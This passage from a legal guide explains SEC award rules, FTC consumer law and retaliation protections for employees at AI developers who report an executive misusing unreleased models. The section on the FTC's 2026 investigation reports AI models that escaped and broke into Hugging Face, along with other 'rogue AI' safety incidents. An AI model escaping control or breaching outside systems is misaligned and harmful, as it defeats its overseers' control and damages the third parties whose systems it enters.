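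Anonymous filing may not hide the employee's identity from the company. If only four people can open the access log, the chief executive may guess who reported him. GAO notes that serving as a witness can also reveal a person's identity, and that agencies generally discuss this risk with them.

SEC staff compare the tip with what they already know and decide whether to pass it to investigators. eCFR's *§ 240.21F-8 Eligibility and forms* lets them require the employee to explain the evidence, hand over any other related information and testify about eligibility for an award. An engineer could be especially useful here, since few investigators will know how to tell from a log whether a model was running a safety test or writing campaign messages. Many people hear nothing after they file, however.

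The SEC received about 27,000 tips in the fiscal year ending September 2025, about 12,000 of them from two people, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Senders labelled 11% of tips as concerning corporate disclosures and financial statements, and another 27% as concerning fraud in the sale of securities. A tip about version B, in which the company breaks a promise to investors, would belong in one of these categories.

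If a case ends with sanctions above $1 million, the SEC's whistleblower office posts a notice of covered action on the agency's website. The office must receive the employee's claim, on Form WB-APP, within 90 calendar days of the notice. The SEC rejects late claims unless the circumstances are extraordinary. Employees should check the notices themselves for the names of executives and subsidiaries as well as the company.

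The SEC does not evaluate claims until all appeals in the underlying case are over, so a defendant who litigates can delay an award by years. Staff then send the claimant a preliminary determination with the proposed percentage and amount, or the reasons for a denial. The claimant can object in writing and add evidence. The commissioners make the final decision, and a claimant can challenge a denial in a federal appeals court. Courts cannot review the size of an award that falls within the range set by Congress.

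### Voluntary, original and useful information

To earn an award, a person must voluntarily give the SEC original information that leads to a successful case. eCFR's *§ 240.21F-4 Other definitions* defines each part of this test.

A tip is voluntary if the employee sends it before the SEC, Congress, another federal authority, a state attorney general or certain other investigators ask the employee or their lawyer about the same subject. A subpoena addressed only to the company does not disqualify its staff. For example, many state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI. An engineer there can still file voluntarily if the attorneys general have not contacted them, but generally can't after answering their questions about the same subject, even if nobody compelled the answers. Questions from the company's own lawyers don't count, because employers are not among the listed authorities.

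Information is original if it comes from the whistleblower's own knowledge or analysis and the SEC does not already have it from someone else. It cannot come entirely from news reports, allegations made in court or government reports, unless the whistleblower was a source for them. Analysis of public material can qualify if it reveals something not generally known. For example, an outside researcher might compare a developer's published figures and show that the developer could not have run the safety tests it described to investors. If the SEC already knows about part of a matter, a whistleblower can still get credit for information that "materially adds" to what the agency knows.

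A tip counts as leading to a case if it was specific, credible and timely enough to make SEC staff open an investigation or look into different conduct, and the SEC then wins a case based at least partly on that conduct. If staff were already investigating that conduct, the tip must have contributed significantly to the success of the case. The access log and the security chief's email from the earlier example could meet either standard.

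The SEC denies claims when its enforcement staff never received the tip or did not use it. An employee can therefore be right about a fraud before anyone else and still receive no award. Someone who tells a newspaper but never files with the SEC also receives no award, even if the article starts the investigation.

The SEC gives no credit for information if a US court finds that the whistleblower broke criminal law to get it. An engineer who found the access log while doing their job is in a much safer position than one who broke into the chief executive's email.

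Someone who took part in the wrongdoing may still receive an award, but a related criminal conviction or deliberately lying to the SEC disqualifies a whistleblower. The agency can permanently bar anyone who makes three or more frivolous claims, and it barred five people in fiscal 2025.

### Officers, lawyers and compliance staff

The people most likely to see evidence against a chief executive often face extra limits on claiming an award. Officers and directors generally get no credit toward an award for allegations that another person brought to them, or for what they learned through the company's procedures for handling possible violations. A chief technology officer who notices the chief executive's name in the access log while fixing a fault can use what she saw, but she generally can't if the head of security gave her the log as evidence of misconduct.

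Similar limits apply to employees whose main duties are compliance or internal audit, to outside firms that do this work or investigate possible violations, and to some outside accountants. A researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities is probably not compliance staff, but someone whose job is to check that colleagues follow the rules on access to models might be. That person should get legal advice before relying on an award.

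These people can still qualify if they reasonably believe that the SEC needs the information to prevent conduct likely to cause substantial financial injury to the company or its investors, or that the company is obstructing an investigation. They can also qualify 120 days after telling their supervisor, the audit committee, the chief legal officer or the chief compliance officer. If one of those people evidently already knew, the 120 days run from when the whistleblower received the information.

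The exception for financial injury is poorly suited to dangers to the public. A compliance officer who fears that a model will help someone attack a power grid would have to explain what the attack would cost the company or its shareholders.

Lawyers cannot use any of these exceptions. They get no credit for privileged communications or for information from representing a client unless the rules on lawyers' conduct allow them to disclose it. A colleague who learns the same facts from a company lawyer may face the same limit, so an engineer should record which facts they saw themselves and which they heard from the legal department.

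### Reporting inside the company first

The SEC does not require employees to report internally. If an employee does so and gives the SEC the same information within 120 days, the SEC treats it as received on the date of the internal report, so the employee keeps priority over anyone who reports it to the SEC in the meantime.

Suppose an engineer takes the access log to the legal department on 1 February 2027, and a colleague sends it to the SEC on 1 March. If the engineer files with the SEC by 1 June, the SEC treats the engineer's information as having come first. A compliance officer who told the chief legal officer on 1 February, with no other exception to rely on, would have to wait until 1 June for the information to qualify for an award.

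An internal report can also strengthen the employee's claim. If it causes the company to investigate and the company gives its findings to the SEC, the employee can get credit for those findings, which may include far more than one engineer could see. To get this credit, the employee must also file with the SEC within the 120 days.

But an internal report may warn the person who is misusing the model. If the chief executive controls the security team, he could restrict access to the logs before SEC staff know they exist. An employee in that position could report to the board's audit committee, file with the SEC on the same day as the internal report, or go only to the SEC. Protection from retaliation also depends on where the employee reports.

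The same 120-day rule covers reports to Congress, other federal authorities and state attorneys general. It does not cover reports to journalists.

### How the SEC sets the amount

An award is between 10% and 30% of the money the SEC collects, and eCFR's *§ 240.21F-5 Amount of award* leaves the amount to the agency's discretion. The range covers all successful whistleblowers in a case combined, so two people may have to share 30%. The SEC pays awards from a fund that it finances with money from sanctions, and an award does not reduce what harmed investors receive.

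According to eCFR's *§ 240.21F-6 Criteria for determining amount of award*, the SEC can raise a whistleblower's award if the information was especially important, the whistleblower gave extensive help or reported internally, or the case serves a law enforcement priority. The SEC may also consider the danger the violation posed to "investors or others". This is one of the few places in these rules where harm to the public counts, but it affects only the size of an award in a case the SEC has already won under securities law.

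The SEC can reduce an award if the whistleblower took part in the violation, waited unreasonably long to report it or interfered with the company's own compliance system. In fiscal 2025 it reduced eight awards for delay, four because the whistleblower had taken part in or profited from the misconduct, and none for interference.

The SEC presumes that a whistleblower should get the full 30% when the maximum award would be $5 million or less, that is, when the SEC expects to collect no more than about $16.7 million. The whistleblower can lose this presumption through delay, involvement in the wrongdoing or interference. The SEC can also refuse the full amount if the whistleblower gave only limited help or if paying it would be against the public interest.

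Suppose a developer pays a $12 million penalty for telling investors that nobody could run its unreleased models alone. The award could range from $1.2 million to $3.6 million, or 10% to 30% of the penalty. Because the maximum is below $5 million, a single whistleblower who reported promptly and helped the investigation would normally get the full $3.6 million. If the developer could pay only $4 million of the penalty, a 30% award would be $1.2 million.

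The SEC can also pay awards on money collected in some related cases, such as a federal prosecution based on the same information, under eCFR's *§ 240.21F-3 Payment of awards*. If prosecutors collected another $8 million from this developer, the maximum award would rise to $6 million. The presumption would no longer apply, so the SEC could choose any amount from $2 million to $6 million. It could not choose a low percentage just because the award would be large.

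An FTC case does not count as a related action. Facebook settled with both agencies in 2019, agreeing to pay penalties of $100 million to the SEC and $5 billion to the FTC. A whistleblower whose tip had led to both cases could have claimed $10 million to $30 million of the SEC penalty, but nothing from the FTC penalty.

A whistleblower would get no award for a $225,000 penalty over a gag clause, the amount Monolith paid, because it is below the threshold. But the SEC can combine proceedings that arise from the same core facts. If the company's chief executive paid another $900,000 in a connected case, the total would be $1.125 million and the maximum award $337,500. The whistleblower would have to show that the gag clause and the executive's conduct were closely enough connected, for example because he had used the clause to keep people from reporting him.

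A whistleblower gets no award from an order that doesn't require the defendant to pay anything. Presto's settlement, in which the SEC imposed no penalty, could not have produced an award by itself. Even a large penalty can lead to no payment to the whistleblower if the defendant has no money left. In fiscal 2025 the SEC approved an award for a whistleblower who had saved its staff considerable time, but paid nothing because it had not yet collected any money. A whistleblower in that position is paid only if the SEC collects money later.

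When company leaders misuse a model, a court order may be more useful than a fine. It could bar the chief executive from running a listed company or require independent approval whenever he uses a model. But such an order adds nothing to a whistleblower's award, so the employee's financial interest is in a large penalty that the company can pay.

### What the SEC has paid

Totals vary greatly from year to year. *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* (Wang, 2026) gives the figures for fiscal 2023, and the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) gives those for 2024. The figures for 2025 come from the report published in February 2026, and those for 2026 come from *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026). The means are calculated from the totals.

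| Fiscal year, ending 30 September | Total awarded | Number of awards | Mean award |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $600 million | 68 | $8.8 million |
| 2024 | $255 million | 47 | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | $60 million | 48 | $1.25 million |
| 2026 | $158 million | 65 | $2.4 million |

A few very large awards make up much of these totals. One award of $279 million, the largest on the SEC's published list, accounted for nearly half of the 2023 total. The 2025 awards give a better idea of what a successful insider might receive. One group of whistleblowers shared more than $4.5 million for exposing their employer's misrepresentations about an investment project. Another group shared about $12 million after meeting investigators many times, and some of its members had suffered hardship for reporting.

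The SEC denied all 24 whistleblower award claims that it decided between October and December 2025, the first quarter of its fiscal 2026, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. It was only the second time since 2016 that the agency had granted no award in the first quarter of a fiscal year.

By 10 August, the SEC had awarded about $88 million to 27 people, a mean of about $3.3 million, which is well above the mean for 2025. Wang's article, on a news site that supports whistleblowers, gives these totals but calls the average award a historic low. It bases this on a median of less than $500,000 that leaves out the largest awards, and it gives no medians for earlier years. The typical award may be at a record low, but these figures don't establish it.

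The SEC distributed the money unevenly. Three people received $77 million of the $88 million, and 14 received less than $500,000 each. The SEC then granted another 38 awards, worth about $70 million, before the fiscal year ended. Smoak, writing for a law firm that represents whistleblowers, still considers the agency stingier than in the years of blockbuster awards, but concludes that it strongly supports the programme.

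Most people who claim an award fail. In fiscal 2025 the SEC paid 48 people, about one in seven, and denied 275. Some of the unsuccessful claims were frivolous, so an employee with strong evidence probably has better odds once a case has succeeded, but getting the SEC to bring a case is harder than winning an award afterward.

Future awards may also be smaller because the SEC is obtaining less money. WilmerHale reports that monetary relief fell to about $1.1 billion in fiscal 2026. Of this, $343 million was civil penalties and the rest was illegal profits and interest, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Reports $1.095 Billion in Fiscal 2026 Ordered Relief* (2026). Awards usually follow cases by a year or more, so the effect on awards may appear later. The SEC also lost 17% of its staff during fiscal 2025, according to Outten & Golden's *SEC Whistleblower Program Results for FY2025* (2026).

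### Unvested shares and urgent warnings

An award may not make up for what a well-paid employee at a leading AI developer loses by reporting. Suppose an engineer has $5 million of unvested shares and would lose them if dismissed. The maximum award from the $12 million penalty, $3.6 million, would not replace them. The SEC would have to collect about $16.7 million for the maximum award to reach $5 million.

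That calculation treats the award as certain. If the engineer thinks there is a one-in-ten chance of an award, the SEC would have to collect about $167 million, almost half of all the civil penalties it imposed in fiscal 2026, for the expected award to equal the value of the shares, even at 30%. Reporting makes more financial sense if the company is unlikely to dismiss the engineer or if a retaliation claim could recover the shares. But an award alone is a poor reason to risk a large stake, and someone who reports for other reasons is better off treating the money as a possible bonus.

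Waiting for the shares to vest could reduce the award, and a colleague might file first. The SEC considers whether there was a legitimate reason for a delay, and it is unlikely to be sympathetic if investors kept losing money while the engineer waited for a payout. In the $12 million case, losing the presumption could reduce the award from $3.6 million to as little as $1.2 million.

Speed matters even more when the harm is still happening. In fiscal 2025 a whistleblower received about $2 million for a tip that led the SEC to open an investigation and alerted its staff to a possible ongoing fraud. The SEC can ask a court for an emergency order to freeze money before it disappears, so an employee who knows that investors will pay for their shares in nine days should put that date at the top of the tip.

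Such a court order protects investors' money but may not affect a model that is already running. Someone who believes a model is about to injure people should first contact whoever can shut it down, such as the security team, the directors or law enforcement. They can still file with the SEC afterwards, and the 120-day rule preserves the date of their first report if it covers the channel they used.

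### Awards from other federal agencies

An employee whose evidence does not fit securities law may qualify for an award from another agency. The Justice Department and the Postal Service pay 15% to 30% of criminal fines above $1 million for tips about antitrust crimes, such as rival developers secretly agreeing on prices. Morgan Lewis' *DOJ Pays First Whistleblower Award Under Antitrust Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026) describes the first award, $1 million from a $3.28 million fine over rigged bids for used cars. The payments rely on the Postal Service's legal authority, so the crime must have affected the Postal Service, although sending documents by mail was enough in that case. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and other derivatives, pays 10% to 30% under a programme much like the SEC's. It could be the better agency for a tip about an executive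 who used a model to manipulate commodity prices. Fuson's *CFTC Grants 15 Whistleblower Awards Totaling Over $158 Million* (2026) reports a total in September close to what the SEC paid in its whole fiscal year. In November the CFTC awarded a further $11 million to 14 people, according to Claims Journal's *CFTC Awards Multiple Whistleblowers Over $11 Million for Tips* (2026). It has also adopted a presumption that smaller awards will be paid at the 30% maximum, as Newsroom America reports. Neither programme pays for a report that an executive secretly used a model for politics, unless he also committed a crime or violation that the programme covers.

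## Taking a warning to the FTC: what consumer-protection law covers and what it offers the employee

An employee who takes evidence to the FTC cannot earn an award, however large the case. The agency can act against unfair practices even if the company has not lied, but only if those practices harm consumers. A chief executive who secretly runs an unreleased model for a political cause may not have harmed any consumers.

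### Deception

The FTC explained in a 1983 policy statement that a misleading claim or omission is deceptive only if it is material, which in consumer law means likely to affect people's choices about a product.

The FTC does not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive, or that a customer lost money. In version B, where the company has promised to prevent such use of its models, a securities fraud case could fail because an uninformed colleague wrote the promise. The colleague's ignorance would not defeat an FTC deception case against the company.

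Materiality is harder to show. Suppose the developer's website states that two people must approve every use of an unreleased model. A hospital that sends patient records to the developer might well care whether one executive can bypass the controls, but a student who uses the chatbot for homework probably would not. The FTC presumes that a company's express claims about its product are material. The company can rebut that presumption, however, and a promise about models that nobody can buy yet is not clearly a claim about a product. If the promise appears only in the prospectus, it is addressed to investors, and the SEC is the better agency to contact.

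A company's silence usually does not count as deception. In 1984 the FTC decided a case against International Harvester, whose tractors could spray hot fuel over a driver who opened the fuel cap. The company knew of the danger and for years gave no adequate warning. The FTC held that saying nothing was not deception, because consumers form no belief about most of what a company leaves unsaid. But it found that the company had still broken the law, because failing to warn drivers was unfair.

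### Unfairness

Under the test Congress wrote into the FTC Act in 1994, a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers could not reasonably have avoided that injury, and the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. Substantial injury usually means lost money or a danger to health or safety. A small loss can count if it falls on many people, but distress or offence alone ordinarily does not. The FTC may treat established public policy as evidence that a practice is unfair, but not as the main basis for its decision. An employee therefore can't rely on the argument that a chief executive's conduct is bad for democracy.

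The injured people do not have to be the company's customers. Neovi ran a website that let users create and send cheques, but it did not properly verify that they controlled the bank accounts. Fraudsters used the site to draw on the accounts of people who had never dealt with Neovi. In 2010 the Ninth Circuit held the company responsible for those people's losses. By the same reasoning, the FTC could act if an AI developer's careless testing let its agents steal money from strangers.

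The FTC's power to act on a small chance of a very large disaster is less certain. In 2016 it ruled against LabMD, a medical laboratory that had exposed a file of patients' data, and reasoned that a practice can be unfair if the potential injury is large, even when its probability is low. When a federal appeals court suspended the order later that year, it did not think an injury with a low probability could be "likely". The court eventually threw out the order for another reason, so the question remains open. In securities law, by contrast, courts weigh probability and magnitude together under *Basic v. Levinson*. An employee who fears a 2% chance of catastrophe would do well to look for smaller injuries that the same practice has already caused or will probably cause.

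### Insiders with too much access: Uber and Ring

The FTC has twice acted against well-known companies over staff who could look at things they had no business looking at.

In November 2014, news reports said that Uber employees had improperly viewed riders' personal data, including their locations, and described an internal tracking tool called God View. One article reported that an Uber executive had suggested hiring researchers to look into the private lives of journalists who criticised the company. Uber responded that it had a strict policy against employees looking at riders' data except for legitimate business purposes, and that specialists continually monitored access.

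According to the FTC's August 2017 complaint, Uber built an automated monitoring system in December 2014 and stopped using it less than a year later. For about six months afterwards, it monitored access only to the accounts of a few prominent insiders, such as executives. It investigated access to other accounts only if an employee reported a colleague. The FTC charged Uber with deception because its practices did not match its public assurances.

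Uber paid no penalty. It accepted a 20-year order that barred it from misrepresenting how it monitored employees' access and required a privacy programme with outside assessments every two years. The FTC tightened the settlement in 2018 after learning that Uber had concealed a second data breach during the investigation.

The case against Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, went beyond a broken promise. In May 2023 the FTC alleged that Ring had given every employee, and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine, access to customers' private videos whether or not they needed it. During the summer of 2017 one employee watched thousands of recordings of women in bedrooms, bathrooms and other private places. A colleague noticed and told a supervisor, who at first dismissed the report, saying such viewing was normal for an engineer. The FTC treated the lax access as unfair. Customers could not avoid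 the harm because they had no way of knowing who was watching.

Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million for refunds, introduce a privacy and security programme, and delete data, models and algorithms derived from videos its staff had unlawfully reviewed. Deletion could be the most expensive of these terms for an AI developer, because retraining a large model costs far more than $5.8 million.

Both cases are useful precedents for an employee with an access log, because a company can break consumer law by letting its own people abuse internal access. Reports by colleagues were important to finding the abuse in both cases. But the FTC was protecting customers' data in both. An unreleased model belongs to the developer, so the FTC would need to show that misusing it also injured consumers or broke a promise to them.

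### Applying the tests to the three versions

In version A, the company has made no statement, so an employee would have to rely on unfairness. The strength of that claim depends largely on what the chief executive had the model do. Suppose he told it to read two million users' private conversations and pick out people who might change their vote. The FTC could argue that, as in Ring, the users suffered an invasion of privacy that they could not have foreseen and gained nothing from it.

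If the model instead used only public records to write persuasive messages to the same people, they may have been manipulated as voters, but nobody took their money, endangered their health or exposed their private data. Calling this a consumer injury would stretch the law a long way. In its 2019 case over the Facebook profiles, the FTC charged Cambridge Analytica with deceiving people who took a personality test by telling them that the app would not collect their names or other identifying information. The FTC did not treat the use of the profiles in politics as a violation.

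The answer changes if the model asks voters for donations to a fake charity, because then people lose money. If the executive uses the company's computing power to help a candidate for federal office, the employee should consider reporting it to the Federal Election Commission. Companies may not contribute to such candidates, and free services can count as a contribution.

Harm to rivals falls under another part of Section 5, which bans unfair methods of competition. If the chief executive had the model break into a rival's systems and delay the rival's next product, FTC antitrust staff might be interested. They would generally look for harm to competition as well as to that rival. Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, so customers, rivals and employees cannot sue under it, but the rival could sue under computer-crime or trade-secret law.

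Version B is the strongest case for the FTC, as it is for the SEC. If the developer has told customers that specialists monitor every use of its unreleased models, but the chief executive has exempted himself, the facts are close to those in the FTC's case against Uber. A promise about customers' own data, such as "No employee can read your conversations without your permission," would make an even stronger case because it is specific and people rely on it when deciding what to type.

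In version C, the executive takes computing power for private gain, which mainly harms shareholders. The FTC would have a case only if customers were harmed too. For example, the company might sell a subscription with guaranteed speed and then slow the service because his private project is using the chips.

### What the FTC can collect and what it can order

For decades the FTC went directly to federal court to recover money for consumers, using a provision that mentions only injunctions. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously held that this provision does not authorise courts to award money. A lower court had ordered the payday lender in that case to pay $1.27 billion.

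The FTC must now seek refunds through a slower administrative process unless the company has broken one of the agency's trade rules. It has to start the administrative case within three years of the conduct. A company can also agree to pay, as Ring did two years after the ruling.

GAO reports that the FTC's consumer-protection cases returned $971 million to consumers or the Treasury in fiscal 2019 and $341 million in fiscal 2024. *AMG* may have contributed to the fall, but one large case can dominate a year's total. In 2020 the total was $5.65 billion, presumably mostly from Facebook's $5 billion penalty.

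An early tip also gives the FTC a better chance of a court order. The provision at issue in *AMG* lets the agency sue when a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. In 2019 a federal appeals court dismissed an FTC case against the drug maker Shire because the conduct had ended years earlier. If the chief executive stops using the model before anyone reports him, the FTC may have to rely on its slower administrative process.

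FTC orders normally last 20 years and can be unusually intrusive. Facebook's 2019 order required a committee of independent directors to oversee privacy, so that Mark Zuckerberg no longer had sole control over those decisions. He must also certify regularly that the company is complying, and he faces personal civil and criminal penalties for a false certification. An order against an AI developer could similarly require an outside assessor to read the access logs for unreleased models, and the chief executive to certify that he has not used any of those models alone.

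The FTC can also bind an executive personally. After a data breach at Drizly, an alcohol-delivery company, the FTC's January 2023 order required the chief executive, James Cory Rellas, to set up a security programme at any sizeable data-collecting business he later led. Unlike an SEC officer-and-director bar, a personal FTC order can cover an executive's later work at a private company.

The terms of an FTC order must bear a reasonable relation to the violation, so a case about misleading subscription prices would not justify rules on who can run a model. The terms must also be precise. The court threw out the LabMD order because it required the laboratory to have reasonable security without specifying what that involved. A requirement to "maintain responsible access to advanced models" would probably be too vague as well, but a requirement to "keep a log of every use for five years" would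 not.

The maximum civil penalty for breaking an FTC order, at the rate set in 2025, is $53,088 per violation, and each day of a continuing failure counts as a separate violation. A developer that ignored a logging requirement for 200 days could owe up to about $10.6 million. An employee whose company is already under an order has reason to read it before writing to the FTC, because a broken term may be easier to prove than a new case of deception or unfairness. Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former head of security, made such a complaint in 2022, alleging that the company had violated a 2011 order.

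### How to report

The FTC accepts reports, including anonymous ones, through its online ReportFraud portal. The process has no equivalent of the SEC's declaration under penalty of perjury or its award deadlines. Reports go into Sentinel, a database that other law enforcement agencies can also search. GAO notes that the FTC uses the database to investigate and build cases but does not resolve individual reports.

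The FTC's online portal is poorly suited to complicated evidence about an AI developer. The FTC's Sentinel database received 845,806 reports of imposter scams in 2024, and a report about an access log could easily go unnoticed among them. An employee can also have a lawyer contact staff in the Bureau of Consumer Protection, the part of the FTC that brings these cases. Investigators can then question the lawyer, and the employee can find out whether the investigators are interested before handing over anything that reveals who sent it.

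An employee who has written a tip for the SEC will need to change it for the FTC. SEC staff want to know which investors saw a statement and when they bought shares. For the FTC, the employee should explain which consumers were affected, what the company told them, what they lost and why they couldn't have protected themselves. If two million private conversations are involved, the employee should give that number in the first paragraph.

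The employee must also choose between anonymity and confidentiality. If the employee files anonymously, the FTC can disclose only the complaint itself, but investigators may be unable to ask what the evidence means. Giving a name in confidence lets the employee help more but carries a greater risk. FTC officials told GAO that they warn people who do this that their names and complaints may be disclosed in some enforcement proceedings. In litigation, the FTC typically asks the court to let only the defendant's outside lawyers see these people's identities. If the judge agrees, the name would be withheld from the chief executive and the company's own legal department.

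### What the employee gets

The FTC offers less to someone who reports wrongdoing than the three other agencies GAO examined in March 2026: the SEC, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which handles retaliation complaints under more than 20 federal laws.

| | SEC | FTC | IRS | OSHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays awards | Yes | No | Yes | No |
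| Keeps identities confidential | Yes, with exceptions | Yes, with exceptions | Yes, with exceptions | Only for certain witnesses |
| Investigates retaliation | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| OSHA accepts retaliation complaints about reports to this agency | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Acts against restrictive NDAs | Yes | No | No | No |

If a developer fires an employee for going to the FTC, therefore, no federal agency is responsible for taking up the case on that ground. FTC officials told GAO that some retaliation might violate the laws they enforce, and that they can refer serious attempts to silence a witness to the Justice Department as possible obstruction of justice. They can also ask a court to order a company not to discourage people from cooperating. These powers protect the FTC's investigation but do not provide the employee with back pay or reinstatement.

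The IRS could be useful in version C. An executive who takes $5 million of computing time for himself may owe income tax on it. At the top federal rate of 37%, the tax would be $1.85 million, and a 20% penalty would bring the total to $2.22 million. That is just above the $2 million that must normally be in dispute for the main IRS award programme to apply. The programme generally pays 15% to 30% of what the agency collects, so the award could be $333,000 to $666,000. The IRS would first have to agree that the executive received a taxable benefit, and he would probably argue that he was testing the model for work.

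### Contracts that obstruct the FTC

The FTC has no counterpart to the SEC's Rule 21F-17. It relies on the general principle that courts will not enforce a contract that is contrary to public policy. In June 2023 its Bureau of Competition, which handles antitrust, published a memo applying this principle to contracts that impede the agency's investigations. According to GAO, the bureau concluded that such terms are unenforceable and warned that very broad confidentiality clauses can discourage people from speaking to the FTC voluntarily. In July 2024 the full Commission took a similar position on contracts that stop franchise owners, such as people who run a branch of a restaurant chain, from reporting their franchisor.

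This gives an employee a defence if the company sues, but it does not punish the company for writing the clause. The memo also came from agency staff, so a judge would not have to follow it. The immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act is firmer because it is in a statute.

Gag clauses affect FTC investigations. Officials told GAO that some people had refused to cooperate, or had limited what they said, because of an NDA. Others agreed to talk but told the company first, as their contracts required. The company could then prepare its answers and shape its witnesses' testimony. If the company's chief executive is under suspicion, that warning could also give him time to change who can see the logs.

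### The FTC Whistleblower Act

The *FTC Whistleblower Act of 2024* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2024) would have given people who report to the FTC much the same position as SEC whistleblowers. Representatives Jan Schakowsky and Lori Trahan, both Democrats, introduced the bill in November 2024 and later received the GAO comparison they had requested. The bill would have provided awards of 10% to 30% of the monetary sanctions the FTC collects. It would also have forbidden retaliation against employees, whether they report internally or to the agency. An employee who won a retaliation case would have received their job back, three times the lost pay with interest, and legal costs.

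The bill would also bar companies from impeding a report, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. Violating the bill would count as violating an FTC rule, so the agency could seek civil penalties for a first offence. Employees could not sign away these rights or be forced to take retaliation claims to private arbitration.

Awards would still have depended on how much money the FTC could collect. Uber paid nothing in its 2017 settlement, so a whistleblower would have received no award. A whistleblower whose information led to Facebook's $5 billion penalty could have received $500 million to $1.5 billion. After *AMG*, cases involving first-time violations would more often end without a payment, as Uber's did, and the ban on retaliation might have mattered to more people than the awards.

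Congress did not pass the bill before its session ended in January 2025. In March 2026, GAO found that the FTC still lacked authority to pay or protect whistleblowers, so no successor had become law by then. Any bill still pending when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

### The FTC's investigation of AI developers

The FTC is already asking how AI developers control their models. On 30 September 2026, it confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over potential risks to consumers. It had opened the inquiry that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Walker (2026) reports in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed in July that its escaped models had broken into Hugging Face,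 a platform where developers share AI models and code.

A senior official said the break-in had made the matter more urgent, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The agency also planned to seek information and testimony from METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. According to Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*, the developers had used METR to investigate their own incidents. METR's staff may therefore know things the companies left out of their public accounts.

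On 14 October the FTC sent civil investigative demands to Anthropic and OpenAI. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News) reports that a spokesperson confirmed this the next day. In each demand, which ran to more than 50 pages, the FTC asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The legal basis is the ban on unfair or deceptive practices, and the list of documents suggests that staff are preparing for both kinds of case. To make a deception case, they could compare the marketing and privacy policies with what happened. For an unfairness case, they could use the incident records to show injury and poor safeguards.

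OpenAI said it would "engage constructively with the FTC" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). On 26 October, the day Anthropic began pitching its shares to investors, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It also sent demands to individuals at other AI companies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic told investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models. The FTC does not appear to have filed a complaint against either developer so far.

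The investigation is about models that acted without permission, while in leadership misuse the model does what an executive tells it to. The demands may still turn up evidence of such misuse. A request for documents about safeguards could cover the rules on who can run an unreleased model, and perhaps the logs that show someone breaking them. An employee could tell FTC staff that such logs exist, what the company calls them and which team keeps them, so that investigators can ask for them directly.

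Once the FTC opens a case, the company must preserve relevant documents. Anyone who destroys them to obstruct the investigation may commit a crime, so an instruction to delete access records would be worth reporting. Knowingly giving the agency a false answer can also be a crime. An NDA cannot excuse an employee from giving testimony that the FTC has lawfully compelled, and employees whose interests conflict with the company's can bring their own lawyer.

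The order in which an employee approaches the agencies also matters more now, because the SEC requires tips to be voluntary. Suppose an engineer receives an FTC demand on 11 January to testify about access to unreleased models. If the engineer files an SEC tip on that subject on 15 January, it is probably too late for an award, whereas a tip on 8 January would have been in time.

Some employees will also consider politics before they file. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, co-chairs President Trump's AI task force. He has accused AI firms of frightening Americans so that lawmakers will build a regulatory "moat" against smaller competitors, Walker reports. Anthropic warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny. None of this makes the investigation improper, and unreleased models had by then broken into outside systems. But the FTC may treat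 a tip about an executive's secret political work differently depending on whose politics the work served. State attorneys general are an alternative, because they come from both parties and many are already investigating OpenAI.

### State consumer law and dangerous development

Most states have their own version of Section 5. The inquiry into OpenAI by 42 attorneys general covers familiar consumer-protection issues. Curi reports that on 14 October a group of attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. Florida's attorney general had already asked a court for a temporary injunction over allegedly inadequate safety measures.

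Other plaintiffs are trying to use consumer law against dangerous AI development itself. According to Walker, a public interest law group sued OpenAI in late September over the Hugging Face break-in, calling the company's conduct an unfair business practice that threatened the public with serious harm. In the broader November lawsuit, Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. They argue that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems and know it. Much of their evidence is the executives' own warnings, including the estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a roughly 25% chance that AI's future goes very badly.

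The plaintiffs don't have to show that a customer was deceived if they can prove that building the systems is itself unfair. But California allows private plaintiffs to bring such a suit only if they lost money or property because of the practice, and a risk to humanity in general does not meet that requirement. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can qualify if it diverted its own resources to respond to a threat to its mission, so the nonprofits may qualify that way. They would then have to persuade a judge to stop or restrict work that legislators have so far allowed. An employee could provide internal test results as evidence, but giving documents to a private plaintiff is riskier than giving them to an agency, because the trade-secret immunity may not apply.

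## Protection from retaliation, and where it stops

Whether a company can lawfully fire an employee for reporting its chief executive depends heavily on whom the employee told. Two federal laws, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, cover reports of securities violations. Both forbid an employer to dismiss, demote, threaten or harass someone for a protected disclosure, but they differ in most other respects.

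| | Dodd-Frank | Sarbanes-Oxley |
|---|---|---|
| Employers covered | Public and private companies | Reporting companies, subsidiaries in their consolidated accounts, and their contractors |
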